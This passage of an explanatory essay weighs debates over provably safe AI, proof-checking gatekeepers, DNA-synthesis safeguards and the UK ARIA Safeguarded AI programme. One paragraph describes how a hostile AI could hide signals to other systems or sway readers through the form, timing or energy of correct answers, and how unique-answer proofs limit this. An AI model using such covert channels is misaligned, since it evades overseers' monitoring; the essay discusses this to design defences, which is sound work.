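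*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are accurate in known domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. The amount of computation needed to calculate anything useful from basic physics is a much bigger problem.

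Dickson also doubts that guarantees can last. Dalrymple and colleagues provide a formula that helps to show why. Suppose an AI provably obeys its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. In reality the AI then obeys the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the braking car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96.5% for one hour of driving, 70% for ten hours and practically zero for a thousand. The car may do much better, but the proof no longer shows it.

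Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough. In the black-box version of Simplex, for instance, the monitor only has to check that the backup could still recover after the next step or two. This approach fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer.

She also rejects Dickson's suggestion that the framework promises a failure rate of zero, and the paper supports her, since it allows guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. But for deliberate misuse, Dickson has a point when he says that limiting the risk to 1% is of little interest. Suppose a DNA machine wrongly accepts one dangerous order in 100, and its mistakes are independent. Someone who submits 100 different dangerous orders has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted (1 − 0.99^100). A limit is useful against attackers only if it is extremely low or holds for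 the worst possible order.

Dickson predicted that AI would help too late. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems but saw little sign that it would help much with models and specifications, which he thought were harder. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, find gaps in it and generate counterexamples for people to consider. AI-written proofs about software have since become much cheaper, which supports the part of their forecasts that they shared. AI has not yet had comparable success with models of biology or human behaviour.

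Finally, even a perfect proof may not describe the buyer's actual machine, which could contain a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to tie each proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. These ideas are reasonable, but her later programme thesis still lists the problem as an open challenge.

### Does the framework only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticises the framework from within the field. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether programs have stated properties, and he says he likes formal verification. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and declined an offer to co-author it.

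He first objects that nobody can usefully verify a network with billions of weights. Ammann largely agrees, but says the framework requires guarantees about outcomes in the world model, not about a large AI's internals. Omohundro, in a comment on her post, also concedes that the usual methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He wants a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world that lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof. The objection therefore doesn't apply to what they propose.

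His main objection is that a developer who adopts the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each danger would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann replies that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. Developers could also reuse one model and specification for many AI systems. Both points are fair, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies. It is more an argument about where to look for mistakes than a reason to avoid proof. Developers need threat modelling to decide what a proof should cover, and a proof can then show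 that one of the listed dangers can't occur if the assumptions hold.

The DNA machine shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed this, and had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Ammann suggests an intermediate test, which is to check whether any protein encoded by a virus's genes could help the virus enter a human cell.

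| Check before the machine makes a sequence | What people have to know first | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is on an approved list (Omohundro) | Which sequences are safe, in the board's judgement | Blocks useful sequences that the board hasn't considered |
| None of its proteins could get a virus into a human cell (Ammann) | How each protein interacts with those on the surface of human cells | Blocks some gene therapies, and doesn't cover poisons |
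| The risk of any harmful use is below a limit (Dalrymple and colleagues) | How molecular structure relates to disease in general | Needs biology that nobody has |

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strong against the general risk limit but does not apply to the approved list. The proof about the list, however, contains no biology. It shows only that the machine keeps to the board's list, so the evidence that the approved sequences are safe has to come from the board's experts.

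A gatekeeper must also guard against hidden messages. A hostile AI could give a correct answer but choose its form to influence whoever reads it or to signal to another system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Another commenter on the post points out that the AI might also signal through the time or energy it takes to answer. And many useful tasks, such as drafting a contract or planning a bus network, have no single correct answer.

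Hatfield-Dodds argues that people won't settle for AI that only produces verified tools. Ordinary machine learning will outperform such tools at many tasks, and someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. That assumes people can state all their problems formally, and most can't. Omohundro also admits that small models running on phones might soon be able to do harm, which would make it harder for governments to insist on gatekeepers. A better proof checker wouldn't remove this difficulty, which is as much political as technical.

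Omohundro thinks formal methods are underrated. He believes powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness in a system that lacks a safety proof, and he blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. The amount of work needed to write proofs by hand explains the slow progress at least as well.

Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects to test it.

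### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

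The plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would create a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA lists 22 funded projects in theory alone. A new non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had joined this part by April 2025.

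ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money. ARIA put the £18 million into the software tools instead.

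In 2026, ARIA dropped the second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, and Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. In the new programme thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and other systems that come with proofs.

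The new direction is better supported than the old one. In HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of attackers tried to break into vehicles, including a helicopter, that ran formally verified software, and they could not breach the verified parts. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals (2026) also cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for programs. Given only the specification, AI models produced a program with a valid proof in 82% of cases in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. People had supplied the specifications, so the benchmark measures the part of the work that Dickson expected AI to do well.

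The call offers £20 million. Teams build and verify a component in six weeks, then a separate team spends a week trying to break it. ARIA's reasons for this second step resemble Fetzer's. The specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may leave out a real line of attack, and the assumptions behind the proof may fail in use. The proofs also cover only attacks on the behaviour of code, not those that deceive staff, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with a supplier's product. ARIA estimates that attacks on code account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

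By late 2026 ARIA's programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims included containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start only in September. The page also described a team working on the supply of medicines that had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies. It gave no measured results for this team or for any other demonstration.

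The demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for is still missing. ARIA said it abandoned physical systems because AI was progressing quickly and cybersecurity was urgent. The decision didn't result from a failed attempt to model physical systems, and under its new thesis ARIA still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the projects ARIA is now starting will mostly test whether AI can help verify software, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds never disputed that it can.

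### Three claims about what proof can replace

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one.

The most modest claim is that proof can replace some tests, as DO-333 already allows for aircraft software. None of the critics discussed here denies this claim.

A more ambitious claim is that proof can replace most other evidence about a bounded system, meaning one with a limited set of actions, an exact rule to obey and surroundings that engineers can describe. This is now realistic for some software. People can learn more about whether Signal's library keeps messages secret from the proof than from any number of trial messages, if they accept the proof's assumptions about cryptography and the processor. A DNA machine with an approved list could be another case, if its makers can also prevent tampering with the hardware.

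The claim weakens as more of the rule concerns the physical world. In the braking car's safety case, for example, the tests of grip and distance limited the overall claim. Ammann thinks electricity grids and supply chains are good candidates for guarantees because the science behind them is well understood. That is plausible, but models of them would need the same kind of measurement as the car's, and ARIA has not yet published results from either area.

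Nothing built so far supports the boldest claim, that proof can replace evidence about how a general-purpose AI behaves, and Ammann doesn't defend it. She says that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. Her programme itself relies to some extent on how the AI it uses behaves. The thesis says that people don't have to trust this AI blindly, but it lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. Evidence on that question will come from testing and studying the models.

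Tegmark and Omohundro's gatekeeper is meant to make such evidence unnecessary. If an AI can affect the world only through actions with valid proofs, its intentions matter much less. But the AI and its gatekeeper then form a bounded system, which can do only work that people know how to specify. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose AI to advise patients about their medicines. A gatekeeper could prove that every dose the AI recommends is below the limit for the patient's weight, but not that the patient will understand the explanation and avoid taking the dose twice.
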